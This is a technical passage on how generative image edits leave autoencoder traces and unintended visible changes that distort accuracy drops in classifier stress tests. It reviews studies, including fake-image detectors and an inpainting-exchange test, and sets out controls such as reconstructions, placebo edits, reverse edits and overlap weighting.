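An edited image can show the correct object and the intended change but still differ from the original photograph in almost every pixel. These low-level differences, or traces, come mainly from the autoencoder. The generator can also change visible content unintentionally, mainly because it has learned which things tend to appear together. Both can distort a measured accuracy drop, but the evidence that ordinary classifiers react to visible changes is much stronger than the evidence that they react to traces.

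### Why an autoencoder loses fine texture

Stable Diffusion 1.4 compresses a 512 × 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. Many slightly different photographs therefore have almost the same latent, and the decoder has to produce one picture that approximates all of them.

If training minimises the squared error, the best picture is an average. Imagine a pixel in a dog's fur that is equally likely to have a brightness of 100 or 140, and a latent that doesn't record which. A decoder that always outputs 100 has an error of 0 half the time and 40² = 1,600 the other half, for an average of 800. A decoder that outputs 120 always has an error of 20² = 400. More generally, for a pixel value $x$, a latent $z$ and an output $a$,

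$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x-a)^2\mid z\right]=\mathrm{Var}(x\mid z)+\left(\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]-a\right)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the output $a$, and the second is zero when $a$ is the average of the values that fit the latent. Light and dark hairs therefore come out as an even grey.

The total variation in the pixel divides in a similar way:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]\right)+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(x\mid z)\right]$$

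The decoder can restore the first part but loses the second. Nebioglu and colleagues argue that random camera noise falls almost entirely into the lost part, because the latent is too small to store it. The restored image should then have less power at high frequencies, which means less variation between neighbouring pixels. Across their images, the autoencoder's error had a correlation of 0.94 with the amount of fine detail in the photograph.

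Averaging explains only some of the artifacts a decoder leaves. Developers also train these autoencoders to match the features of another network and to generate realistic detail, so a decoder may produce plausible hairs instead of a grey patch. The inpainted images in the same study had a faint grid-like pattern at high frequencies, which loss of detail can't create. Earlier research attributes such patterns to upsampling, the step that enlarges a small grid into a full picture.

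### How an edit to one region changes the rest

Inpainting is a form of editing in which the user marks a region and the generator fills it in. With an edit mask $M$ for the region and $R$ for the denoising procedure, the result is

$$\tilde x=D\left(R(E(x),M)\right)$$

Even if $R$ leaves the latents outside the mask unchanged, the decoder still redraws the pixels there. On average, 43% of the total pixel change in an inpainted image lay outside the edited region. In one example, an edit to a person's nose visibly distorted an eye.

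Nebioglu and colleagues measured how far each stage shifted the frequency content of the unedited background. The autoencoder round trip alone shifted it by 17.9 units. Adding the denoising network, with the background latents frozen, gave 18.2, and full inpainting gave 18.4. The round trip therefore reproduces 17.9/18.4 = 97.3% of the full shift. Distances like these don't always add up, so this percentage isn't the autoencoder's exact share, but it is strong evidence that the autoencoder is the main source. The percentage describes only pixel patterns, so it doesn't mean that the autoencoder causes 97% of any classifier's accuracy drop.

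To test whether fake-image detectors (networks that predict whether a picture is generated) rely on this shift, the researchers pasted the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region:

$$x_{\text{exchange}}=M\odot\tilde x+(1-M)\odot x$$

They call this inpainting exchange. The generated content stays exactly the same, so a detector that recognises it should still find it. They built 30,000 sets of matching original, inpainted and exchanged images from photographs of faces, streets, rooms and everyday scenes, using three generators. Half of the edits covered less than about 4% of the picture. All three versions went through the same JPEG compression, so detectors couldn't use file format to tell them apart.

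The table shows how accurately six of the detectors separated originals from edited images. Guessing would score 50%. Hive and Sightengine are commercial services.

| Detector | Accuracy with ordinary inpainting (%) | Accuracy after the exchange (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2 | 55.4 |
| DDA | 97.6 | 58.4 |
| B-Free | 97.4 | 81.1 |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6 | 56.2 |
| Hive | 91.4 | 54.8 |
| Sightengine | 92.6 | 55.5 |

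B-Free seems the most robust, but mostly because of the large edits. Its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 56.0% when the edit covered at most a fifth of the picture.

The exchange might have confused the detectors in some other way, such as by creating a seam or an odd mixture of real and generated pixels. So the researchers varied these factors separately and counted how often Corvi2023 classified each version as fake.

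| Image | Called fake (%) |
|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1 |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder, with no edit | 91 |
| Inpainted image with the original pixels pasted back inside the region | 88 |
| Ordinary inpainted image | 89 |
| Inpainted image with the original pixels pasted back outside the region | 11 |
| Image from RePaint, an inpainting method with no autoencoder | 10 |

Replacing all the generated content with real pixels made almost no difference to the detections, while restoring the background removed most of them. A seam can't explain this, because the image with real pixels inside the region also has a seam. Smoothing the seam also left the detectors close to guessing.

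People can sometimes see traces of this kind. When 153 people judged single images, they recognised 63.8% of the inpainted images as edited and 56.2% of the exchanged ones. The difference was largest for photographs of faces (70.6% against 55.1%) and negligible for indoor scenes, probably because people notice small distortions in a face. A decoder can therefore slightly change the appearance of a person the tester did not mean to edit.

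Software settings matter as much as the choice of generator. Corvi2023 was 95.1% accurate on images made with the default settings of Diffusers, a popular programming library, but only 56.7% accurate when an option that preserves most of the background was used. Reporting only the generator used in a stress test therefore omits settings that strongly affect the traces in the images.

### When the traces disappear

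An image that has been through an autoencoder changes very little the second time, because the decoder can already produce it. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, used this to study how long autoencoder traces last. The method makes an autoencoder copy of an image, runs both through DINOv3 and measures how much their features differ. A small difference suggests that the image came from the same autoencoder.

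The traces were specific to each decoder. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs, the matching decoder identified 94% to 100% of the images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, while nearly identical decoders identified 7% to 42%. For Stable Diffusion XL, one released version of the autoencoder identified 7% of the images and another identified all of them. Pandey found the matching version only after the planned test had failed, but the difference is too large to be chance. A tester who measures the effect of one decoder can't assume that an updated version leaves the same traces.

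Ordinary image processing can hide the traces. A detector that Pandey trained on photographs and their autoencoder copies found 97.4% of unprocessed images from three generators. Shrinking the images by a quarter reduced this rate by only 2.7 percentage points, but shrinking them and then saving them as fairly compressed JPEGs reduced it by 19 points, and enlarging them by half reduced it by 24.5. On a larger set from eight generators, a mild blur reduced the detector's rate from 78.1% to 55.6%.

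On Chameleon, a collection of photographs and generated images from the web, the detector found only 49.2% of the generated images. It found 75% of those whose width and height were both multiples of 64, as is usual for generator output, but 42% of those whose dimensions weren't both multiples of 8 and had almost certainly been resized. Processing explains only some of the misses. Some of the images may come from generators with unfamiliar autoencoders, and none of the eight autoencoders Pandey tried restored the signal.

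Most generated stress tests use pictures straight from the generator, so their traces are probably stronger than those in generated images from the web. Resizing the pictures for a classifier may not remove these traces. When Pandey shrank Stable Diffusion's 512-pixel images to 256 pixels before making the copy, the area under the ROC curve fell by at most 0.03. For Midjourney's 1,024-pixel images, which shrank four-fold, it fell from 0.99 to 0.73. Blur and compression can also hide traces, but they remove more of the original detail and add artifacts of their own.

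### Properties that change together

Unintended changes to visible content arise instead because a generator learns from captioned photographs what usually appears with each word. If many photographs of lifeguards show muscular men, the generator will often produce a muscular man when the prompt says only "lifeguard". This probably explains why Prabhu and colleagues' lifeguard edit changed the woman's build and apparent gender.

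Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the caption, can strengthen such associations. Let $b$ be a person's build and $c$ the caption. With a guidance strength of $w$, an idealised generator produces each build with probability

$$p_w(b)\propto p(b)\left[\frac{p(b\mid c)}{p(b)}\right]^w$$

Suppose 20% of people in the training photographs are muscular, but 60% of lifeguards are. Without extra guidance ($w=1$), 60% of generated lifeguards would be muscular. This would rise to 90% at $w=2$ and nearly 100% at LANCE's setting of 7.5. Real generators don't follow this formula exactly, and LANCE's reuse of attention maps preserves some of the original picture. But the formula shows how guidance can turn a moderate tendency in the training data into an almost universal change in the test.

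This sort of change doesn't average out over a large test. If every edit to "lifeguard" also changes the person's build, a thousand edits precisely measure the combined effect of both changes. The same problem appears in Pérez-García and colleagues' X-rays, where chest drains disappeared along with the collapsed lungs.

Other unintended changes occur when an editor fails to preserve an object. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used generative image editors to add camouflage to photographs of military vehicles. When they requested netting, one output had an unrealistically large gun barrel and another had no barrel at all. Since the task was to distinguish similar vehicles, a changed barrel could easily affect the answer.

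Classifiers clearly react to changes of this kind. In Vendrow and colleagues' pictures of plates, all made by the same generator, removing the food lowered accuracy far more than adding grass did. The evidence on low-level traces is more mixed, partly because many of the studies don't measure what happens in a stress test.

### Networks trained to recognise generated images

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, generated counterparts to photographs from eight ImageNet categories, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model captioned all 10,400 photographs, and four recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, made 32,200 pictures from the captions. A network built on V-JEPA, an encoder trained on video, separated real from generated images almost perfectly within each category, although many of the generated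 pictures look like photographs to people.

Some of this accuracy may come from differences in file format and size rather than from artifacts left by the generators. ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files in many sizes, and the paper describes no step that gave both groups the same format and dimensions. Such differences alone can be enough to separate photographs from generated images. In Chameleon, Pandey found that all 14,863 photographs are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images is.

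If a network can separate the two groups, it can in principle treat them in completely different ways. Let $D(x)$ be 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image, and let $y^*(x)$ be the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. The following classifier is always right on generated images and always wrong on photographs:

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}y^*(x) & \text{if } D(x)=0\\ 1-y^*(x) & \text{if } D(x)=1\end{cases}$$

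Odunlami and colleagues trained a network on correctly labeled generated images and incorrectly labeled photographs. It misclassified about 0.5% of the generated images and 99.25% of the photographs. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network, and in the networks they trained normally, errors on the two kinds of image were correlated. The experiment shows only that good results on generated images don't guarantee good results on photographs.

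Architectures commonly used in stress tests can also detect these traces. Nebioglu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise inpainted images, and its accuracy fell from 97.3% on those images to 55.7% on exchanged images, in which the background had been restored. However, this network was trained to detect traces, so an ImageNet classifier, which is trained to name objects, may not respond to them in the same way.

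A classifier can register a trace without making a mistake because of it. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features that enter the last layer, and let $w_y$ and $w_k$ be the layer's weights for the correct label and for a rival label. Leaving out constants, the classifier prefers the correct label as long as

$$(w_y-w_k)\cdot\varphi(x)>0$$

If a trace shifts the features by $\delta$, the left side changes by $(w_y-w_k)\cdot\delta$. A fake-image detector can use a shift in any direction, but the classifier's answer changes only if the shift is large enough in a direction that distinguishes the labels.

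The same shift could matter more in a difficult image, such as one of a husky half hidden by snow, as with the rendered mug that is barely recognisable at full size. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is for traces.

### Training on copies and testing on photographs

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, passed 100,000 ImageNet photographs from 200 categories through the autoencoders of three generators. They trained classifiers on the copies and tested the classifiers on real photographs. They repeated this with images filtered to keep only fine or only coarse detail.

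| Training images | Accuracy on full images (%) | Accuracy on fine detail only (%) | Accuracy on coarse detail only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.0 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 copies | 70.5 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL copies | 69.7 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
| Flux copies | 70.6 | 37.7 | 63.4 |

The autoencoders evidently remove or alter fine detail that helps identify objects. But on full images the loss was only 2.4 to 3.3 points, presumably because shape and colour were usually enough. Flux did no better on fine detail than Stable Diffusion 1.5, although its latent stores more numbers per cell. Nebioglu and colleagues did find smaller background changes with a Flux model than with Stable Diffusion 1.4, so smaller pixel changes don't necessarily preserve the detail a classifier needs.

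In a stress test, the network instead trains on photographs and is tested on generated images, so the loss may differ from 2.4 to 3.3 points. It could be larger, because a network trained on copies can learn to rely on coarse shapes, while one trained on photographs can't adapt when the fine detail changes. It could also be smaller, because networks trained on copies may learn decoder patterns that are missing from photographs. The table is good evidence that the copies differ from photographs in a way that matters for recognition, but it can't be used to correct stress-test results.

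Training on fully generated pictures introduces further differences from real data. In their main experiment, Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures from thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompts contained only category names, newer generators generally produced worse training data, even though their pictures looked better. One reason is texture, since the gap between real and generated training data was wider for networks given only 9-by-9-pixel patches than for networks given only depth maps, which contain shapes but no texture. Another is that newer generators tended to produce a narrower range of pictures for each category. A classifier trained on only a few typical views of a bear will struggle to recognize real bears, even if every training picture is free of generator artifacts.

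The camouflage study has a similar difficulty. Stein and colleagues trained an object detector on mixtures of ordinary and edited photographs, and it generally did best on real camouflaged vehicles when 25% of the training images were edited. Larger shares may have done worse because the detector overfit to editing artifacts, but they also left it fewer clean views of the vehicles. The researchers suspected that differences in sharpness made one editor's images worse for training than the other's, so they tried blurring those images or passing them through a second generator. Neither step helped consistently.

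For multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline, training on images from the Qwen editor lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9 out of 100. Generator artifacts aren't needed to explain a drop of this size, because covering the training images with plain black bars, which contain no such artifacts, lowered the score to 71.2. Some of the drop may also be chance, since standard deviations between training runs were as high as 4.6 points.

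### Testing networks that learned from photographs

A network is comparable to a model in a stress test only if it was trained on photographs and then given generated images. The most direct result of this kind is from LANCE, where passing photographs through the generator without an edit changed the accuracy of four classifiers by at most 0.35 points.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found that ResNet-50 networks trained on photographs classified generated pictures fairly well, and that pictures from newer generators tended to be easier. This is evidence against a large general penalty for generated images, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect of traces. A generator that places one typical bear in the middle of the picture makes the task easier, which could more than offset the errors that traces cause. Artifacts can therefore make an accuracy drop look too small as well as too large,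 because generated pictures that are easier than the original photographs can hide part of the harm that the intended change causes.

One reason for the small effects may be that DINOv3 and CLIP seem to discard most of the difference between an image and its autoencoder copy before their final layers. Pandey measured how far an image's representation moved at different layers when an autoencoder copied the image. At intermediate layers, this distance separated photographs from generated images moderately well, with areas under the ROC curve of up to 0.78 for DINOv3 and 0.85 for CLIP. At the final layers, which classifiers normally use, the values were 0.52 and 0.59, close to guessing. A detector trained on the final layer of DINOv3 still flagged half of the autoencoder copies, so some of the difference remains there. Pandey didn't test a network trained on labels, such as ResNet-50, which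 may behave differently.

A low score on synthetic images can also have nothing to do with artifacts. Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025), in *What's in Common?*, showed vision-language models two scenes and asked which objects appeared in both. GPT-4o, the best model in the study, was right on 35% of the questions in Common-O Bench, where 45% of the examples are real and the rest come from a 3D engine. On a second, fully rendered set, the best score was about 1%. But the scenes in that set contain 8 to 16 objects instead of 3 to 7, and an answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the right objects.

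The number of objects alone could explain much of the difference. If a model judges each object correctly with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ objects right with probability $q^n$. A score of 35% with five objects corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.81, and with twelve objects the same $q$ gives about 8%. The remaining gap between 8% and 1% might come from the rendered look, but objects in crowded scenes are also smaller and easier to confuse. Separating these explanations would require comparing photographs and renderings of equally crowded scenes.

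## Running controls that separate artifacts from the change under test

Testers can separate the effect of a requested change from the effects of artifacts by using controls, which are sets of images that go through part of the same editing process but lack the requested change. Each control accounts for only some of the artifacts, so it helps to start by listing what contributes to the drop in performance.

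### The parts of a drop

Let $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ be the drop that the requested change would cause in an otherwise perfect image. Let $\Delta_{\text{side}}$, $\Delta_{\text{trace}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{label}}$ be the drops that unintended changes, low-level traces and label damage would each cause alone. The measured drop is then

$$D=\Delta_{\text{target}}+\Delta_{\text{side}}+\Delta_{\text{trace}}+\Delta_{\text{label}}+I$$

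The last term, $I$, is the interaction, the total effect minus the sum of the four separate effects. It is positive if, for example, traces cause errors only when snow already hides half the dog. It is negative if snow and traces cause errors on the same photographs, because each misclassified photograph counts as only one error.

| Control | What it measures or removes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
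| Reconstruction | Harm from inversion and decoding | Artifacts that appear only when the prompt changes |
| Placebo edit | Harm common to edits of that size | Unintended changes tied to the requested one |
| Original pixels pasted back | Traces and unintended changes outside the edited region | Everything inside the region |
| Originals given the same processing | Traces from the autoencoder, resizing and compression | Artifacts from denoising |
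| Second generator | Artifacts peculiar to one generator | Faults that both generators share |
| Reverse edit | Harm that occurs in both directions | Unintended changes that reverse with the requested one |

None of these controls removes label damage, which could account for more than half of the drop for three of LANCE's four classifiers. People have to find the affected images, and the tester should remove them from both the edited set and the control set.

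### What LANCE's reconstructions rule out

For a reconstruction control, the tester puts each photograph through the whole editing process without changing the prompt. When Prabhu and colleagues did this, the accuracy of their four classifiers hardly changed, so they concluded that the image generation process hadn't caused the drop in accuracy on LANCE's edits.

The result supports part of that conclusion. The reconstructions went through inversion, guided denoising and the decoder, so those steps evidently do little net harm. The largest change in top-one accuracy was for CLIP, which classified about two fewer images correctly out of 576. The share of images with the correct label among CLIP's top five answers rose by 0.7 points, however, so some individual predictions did change.

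But only the edited images were denoised with a changed caption. Null-text inversion tunes the empty caption so that denoising with the old caption reproduces the photograph. With a new caption, there is no photograph to match, so nothing corrects the errors that build up during denoising. The edited images were also much further from the originals, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 55.4, compared with 13.6 for the reconstructions.

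A reconstruction would not reveal some editing artifacts. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), a baseline method gave people glowing teeth when it edited them to smile, and its images became far less realistic as the edits got stronger. *Causal-Adapter* reports that a null-text edit to make a man look old also gave him glasses with one inversion caption but not with another.

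The FID figures can't settle how much of this happened in LANCE, because FID also rises with the intended change. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{FID}=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

Suppose the spread $\sigma$ stays the same. If the requested change shifts the average by 3 and artifacts shift it by another 1, the FID is 16. A flawless edit that shifts the average by 4 gives the same FID. Turning photographs into paintings should produce a large FID even if the generator makes no mistakes. Some photographs also have several surviving edits, so the edited set contains a different mix of photographs, which adds to the distance.

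A tester could make the reconstruction control stricter by rewording the caption without changing its meaning, for example from "huskies pulling a sled" to "a sled pulled by huskies". The generator then has to follow a new caption, as in a real edit, but the picture should stay the same.

### Placebo edits

For a placebo edit, the tester requests a change of similar size that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a different colour for the sled driver's jacket. The drop from placebo edits to target edits estimates $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ better than the drop from originals to target edits.

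*Shift-Reliance Alignment* measured the effect of placebo edits on two small vision-language models. It used inpainting to replace object-sized patches of background, avoiding every labelled object, and then asked the models whether a given object was present. The placebo edits moved the log-odds of a "yes" by 0.32 to 0.41, while erasing the object itself moved them by 2.8 to 3.8. If the probability of a "yes" starts at 50%, adding 0.4 to the log-odds brings it to about 60%, and adding 2.8 brings it to about 94%. The effects of two placebo edits to the same image differed by only 0.14 to 0.18, so most of the effect was common to both.

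The fullest set of controls comes from Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. They erased polyps, tumours and other lesions from 219 medical images and asked models whether the finding was there. For each erased image they made a control edit, in which the same tool filled a region of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. Their score is the difference between two rates:

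$$\mathrm{ESG}=P(\text{denied}\mid\text{lesion erased})-P(\text{denied}\mid\text{control edit})$$

A model "denies" the lesion if it answers that the finding is absent or refers the case to someone else. A model scores zero if it always gives the same answer or if it denies the lesion whenever it detects editing. Nine commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. MedScope-4B, a small model the researchers trained on such images, denied 90.4% of erased lesions and 14.6% of lesions left intact by a control edit, for a score of 0.758.

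An early version of the model, trained on erased images but no control edits, denied 43.2% of intact lesions when the edit was elsewhere in the picture. It had evidently learned to treat signs of editing as evidence that a lesion was gone. Adding control edits to its training lowered the figure to 16.0%. A test with only erased images would have missed this problem, because denying the lesion is the correct answer for those images.

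A placebo edit should match the target edit in size and preferably in place. Gurram and colleagues also edited a ring around the intact lesion to check whether the edit's location mattered. With one tool, the early model reported 20.3% of lesions as absent after the ring edit and 12.6% after an edit further away, so the distant edit may have understated the harm from editing. With another tool, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some images have no room for a matching edit elsewhere. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) found that greying out an object lowered vision-language models' score margins by 0.97 logits more than greying out an equal area elsewhere, but it could make this comparison on only some of the images.

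*What Generation Knows* (2026) avoids the problem of place by making the control change inside the edited region itself. A program finds the region from the pixels that changed most and applies simple operations that don't move, add or redraw anything. It then scales the change so that its root-mean-square size in the region $M$ matches that of the real edit. If $X$ is the original, $X_v$ the edited image and $D$ the direction of the harmless change, the control is

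$$X_n=X+\alpha D,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\mathrm{RMS}_M(X_v-X)}{\mathrm{RMS}_M(D)}$$

This control matches the amount of change but not the kind, because it is identical to the original outside the region and so lacks the traces a decoder leaves there.

When the two edits differ in size, the resulting bias has a theoretical limit. Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, proves that if a model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of visual change, the bias is at most $L$ times the average mismatch between the edits. For a large network, $L$ may be so big that this limit is of little practical use, so it is better to match the edits closely.

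LANCE's random-word edits are the nearest thing it has to a placebo set. They are about as far from the originals as the target edits are, with an FID of 51.6. Using them as the baseline nearly reverses the ranking of the classifiers by accuracy drop. CLIP has the largest raw drop, at 8.0 points, but the smallest corrected drop, at 1.9. ConvNeXt has the smallest raw drop, at 4.2 points, but the second-largest corrected drop, at 4.6. Both sets of edits lower top-five accuracy by about 3.2 points on average. The corrected figures are rough because a random word can change something that matters, possibly including the labelled object. A proper placebo set would use words chosen to be harmless and go through the same filters and the same number of attempts as the target edits.

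A placebo edit can't correct for an unintended side effect of the target edit. Changing a jacket's colour, for example, can't show how much of the lifeguard result is due to the person also becoming muscular. To measure that, the tester has to change only the person's build, much as Vendrow and colleagues did with the food on the plates.

### Pasting the original pixels back

When an edit covers a known region, a program can copy the original pixels back everywhere else. Any remaining drop in accuracy must then come from inside the region or from the seam. The same operation made most fake-image detectors fail on inpainted photographs. In a stress test, comparing accuracy before and after the copy measures the effect of changes outside the region, so a three-point rise means those changes had lowered accuracy by about three points.

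The same method can protect the object when the edit changes the background. In *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement*, Uluirmak and Kurban (2026) pasted the original subject into most of their new backgrounds with a soft-edged mask. They then compared the inside of the subject with the original and discarded images that differed too much. This check is sensible because pasting can also introduce errors. Pasting doesn't help when the edit adds snow or turns a photograph into a painting, because those edits are supposed to alter the whole picture.

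Gurram and colleagues pasted the lesion back into the erased image. Their early model had denied 86.7% of erased lesions but denied only 7.0% once they were pasted back, close to the 4.2% after a distant control edit. However, the editing tool had filled only five pixels beyond the edge of each lesion, so little more than a thin rim of edited tissue remained after pasting. The rim therefore rarely caused a denial, but the test provides less evidence about the filled-in texture, which the lesion now covered.

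### Giving the originals the same processing

Many editors that follow instructions have no inversion step that a tester could rerun without an edit. If the autoencoder is public, the tester can still encode and decode the originals and use the results as the baseline:

$$D'=A\big(D_{\text{dec}}(E(x))\big)-A(\tilde x)$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $E$ and $D_{\text{dec}}$ are the encoder and decoder, and $\tilde x$ is the edited image. Nebioglu and colleagues found that this round trip reproduces nearly all of the shift in pixel patterns outside an edited region. The decoder must be the same version the editor uses.

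File format also needs to be controlled. Uluirmak and Kurban built a set of 25,624 images to test detectors of replaced backgrounds, with controls that go through the same processing as the edits. In the first release, the untouched photographs were lossless files, while all the controls and most of the edited images were JPEGs. A simple classifier that used only file properties, such as format and size, flagged 29.8% of the untouched photographs and 100% of the controls as edited. In the new release, all versions of a photograph have the same format and JPEG quality, and the classifier flags almost equal shares of untouched photographs (88.9%) and controls (89.8%). The difference in file format accounted for much of the effect that an earlier analysis had attributed to the detectors' sensitivity to re-encoding.

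Processing the control too heavily also distorts the result. One of the detectors, B-Free, flagged as generated 94% of the photographs whose backgrounds had been through an autoencoder, compared with 35% of untouched ones. It also generally rated these controls as more likely to be generated than photographs with one added or removed object. The edits had changed a small region, while the autoencoder had left traces across the whole background. If a classifier reacted the same way, subtracting such a control would remove more than the effect of the edit's artifacts and make the corrected drop too small.

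Edited images can have more visible artifacts than the originals even when both are processed the same way. Luo and colleagues applied the same resizing and compression to the originals and edits in their missing-parts test, but people still gave the edits an average artifact score of 2.8 out of 5, compared with 1.4 for the originals.

### Repeating the test with another generator

If a drop in score comes from one generator's artifacts, it should change when the tester switches generators. Gurram and colleagues remade the images for 125 of their cases with four editing tools. MedScope-4B scored higher than three leading commercial models with every tool, but the size of its lead varied. Its advantage over Gemini 4 Argon was 0.10 with TELEA, an older algorithm that fills a hole from the surrounding pixels, and 0.25 with Stable Diffusion. Some of that difference may be chance, but it is a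 reason to trust the models' ranking more than the gaps between their scores.

*Is This Edit Correct?* (2026) reports a similar result for a benchmark of image editors. The researchers rebuilt its starting images with FLUX.2 Dev instead of Qwen-Image, and the editors' ranking stayed largely the same.

Agreement between generators is weaker evidence when they are closely related. For example, two latent diffusion models trained on similar web photographs may both make lifeguards muscular. Where the edit allows it, a second editor without an autoencoder is therefore more informative than a newer version of the first editor.

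Even without artifacts, results can differ between editors because some make the requested change more reliably than others. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compared three editors on the same photographs and counted the edits that passed a validator, reached the target and left the main object intact. The best editor succeeded in only 38.8% of cases on average. An editor that often fails to add the snow will produce a smaller drop in performance, however clean its images are, so testers should compare editors only on successful edits.

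### Making the reverse edit

Adding snow to clear photographs and removing it from snowy ones should have opposite effects on accuracy, while the harm from editing should occur both times. If snow costs $c$ points and editing costs $a$ points, the two drops are

$$d_{\text{add}}=c+a,\qquad d_{\text{remove}}=-c+a$$

so $c$ is half their difference and $a$ is half their sum. Suppose adding snow lowers accuracy by 12 points and removing it raises accuracy by 4, which is a drop of −4. Snow then costs 8 points and editing costs 4.

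The calculation assumes that the generator adds and removes features equally well, which is often untrue. In *Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters* (2026), adding a finding to a chest X-ray moved a classifier's probability by 0.192 towards the requested answer, but removing one moved it by only 0.113. Something in every edited X-ray may make the classifier more likely to report disease, but it is at least as plausible that the generator adds signs of disease more convincingly than it removes them.

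A reverse edit can expose an artifact. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) describes an edit from cloudy to sunny weather that failed to preserve the cars. Sunshine shouldn't make cars much harder to detect, so a drop in detection on such images would suggest a problem with the editor. But a reverse edit can't isolate a side effect that also reverses. If turning a swimmer into a lifeguard makes the person more muscular, and the reverse edit makes them less muscular, build changes along with occupation in both directions.

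### Calculating a corrected drop

The figures in this example are invented. Two models classify the same photographs, their reconstructions, placebo edits and target edits.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals (%) | 90 | 84 |
| Accuracy on reconstructions (%) | 89 | 84 |
| Accuracy on placebo edits (%) | 80 | 83 |
| Accuracy on target edits (%) | 76 | 74 |
| Raw drop (points) | 14 | 10 |
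| Drop from reconstructions (points) | 13 | 10 |
| Drop from placebo edits (points) | 4 | 9 |

Model B looks more robust on the raw drop, and the reconstruction control changes almost nothing. The placebo edits reverse the ranking because most of Model A's drop comes from artifacts that appear only during editing. The requested change itself seems to account for only 4 points of that drop.

As with the raw drop, the tester should average within each photograph first. With $\bar a_i^{\text{placebo}}$ and $\bar a_i^{\text{target}}$ as the shares of correct answers on the two kinds of edit of photograph $i$,

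$$\text{corrected drop}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar a_i^{\text{placebo}}-\bar a_i^{\text{target}}\right)$$

The subtraction isolates the requested change only if the effects add up, meaning that artifacts do as much harm in the target edits as in the placebo edits. Suppose a flawless version of the requested change would lower Model A's accuracy by 12 points, and artifacts alone lower it by 10. Those add up to 22, but the measured drop is only 14. The interaction is therefore −8 points, because on 8% of the photographs either problem alone would have caused an error. Subtracting 10 from 14 gives a corrected drop of 4 points, far less than the true 12, and Model A is the less robust model after all.

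Reporting both the corrected and raw drops gives a range that contains the true effect if artifacts and the requested change only cause errors, and cause the same ones together as they do separately. The range is 4 to 14 points for Model A and 9 to 10 for Model B, so these results don't establish which model is more robust. The true effect could be smaller than the corrected drop if some errors occur only when artifacts and the requested change are both present.

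If the original pixels can be pasted back into both sets, the tester can check for an interaction by calculating the corrected drop before and after pasting. If the corrected drop rises from 4 points to 11 when there are fewer artifacts, the effects clearly aren't additive, and the second figure is probably more accurate.

### Weighting images by how real they look

Another approach is to give more weight to the test images that look most like real ones. Wang used it to audit whether vision-language models can read candlestick charts, which show how a price moved over time. The audit inserts trading signals into charts and checks whether the models respond. A classifier could tell the altered price histories from ordinary ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, so the models might have been responding to signs of the alteration.

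Let $X$ be the measured background features of a chart and $e(X)$ the probability, given those features, that the chart is an altered one. Overlap weighting gives each altered chart the weight $1-e(X)$, so charts that are obviously altered count for little. If the response to a chart is the sum of a real effect $\zeta(X)$, an artifact effect $a(X)$ and random noise, the weighted average estimates

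$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ow}}\left[\zeta(X)+a(X)\right]$$

where "ow" refers to the reweighted set of charts. Wang's proposition is that weighting changes which charts count but leaves the artifact term in place. The average equals the real effect only under a further condition, such as that the artifacts average to zero or that a control subtracts them.

Applied to a stress test, the problem looks like this. Suppose a requested change costs 3 points on every image. Artifacts cost another 10 points on the half of the images with $e=0.9$ and 4 points on the half with $e=0.5$. The unweighted drop is 10 points. The weighted drop is

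$$\frac{0.1\times 13+0.5\times 7}{0.1+0.5}=8$$

which is closer to 3 but still mostly artifact. Placebo edits with the same weights and artifacts would show a drop of 5 points, and subtracting it gives the correct answer.

In the chart audit, the models still failed to use the signals after weighting. Wang scored each matched pair of charts 1 if the model's forecast moved in the right direction, 0 if it moved in the wrong one and 0.5 if it didn't move. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.430 before weighting and 0.405 after, where 0.5 is chance. Wang calls the finding stable, which is fair for that failure. But weighting also lowered the area under the ROC curve for recovering the signals from about 0.5 to about 0.3 for all seven models, so the reweighted charts evidently differ from the full set in ways that affect the results.

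Weighting is likely to work worse for edited photographs. Detectors can recognise many of them almost perfectly from decoder traces, so nearly every image would have a weight close to zero, and the result would depend on the few exceptions. Those exceptions may be the weakest edits, since a photograph with barely visible snow looks more real than one with a blizzard.

### A model that did well on the controls

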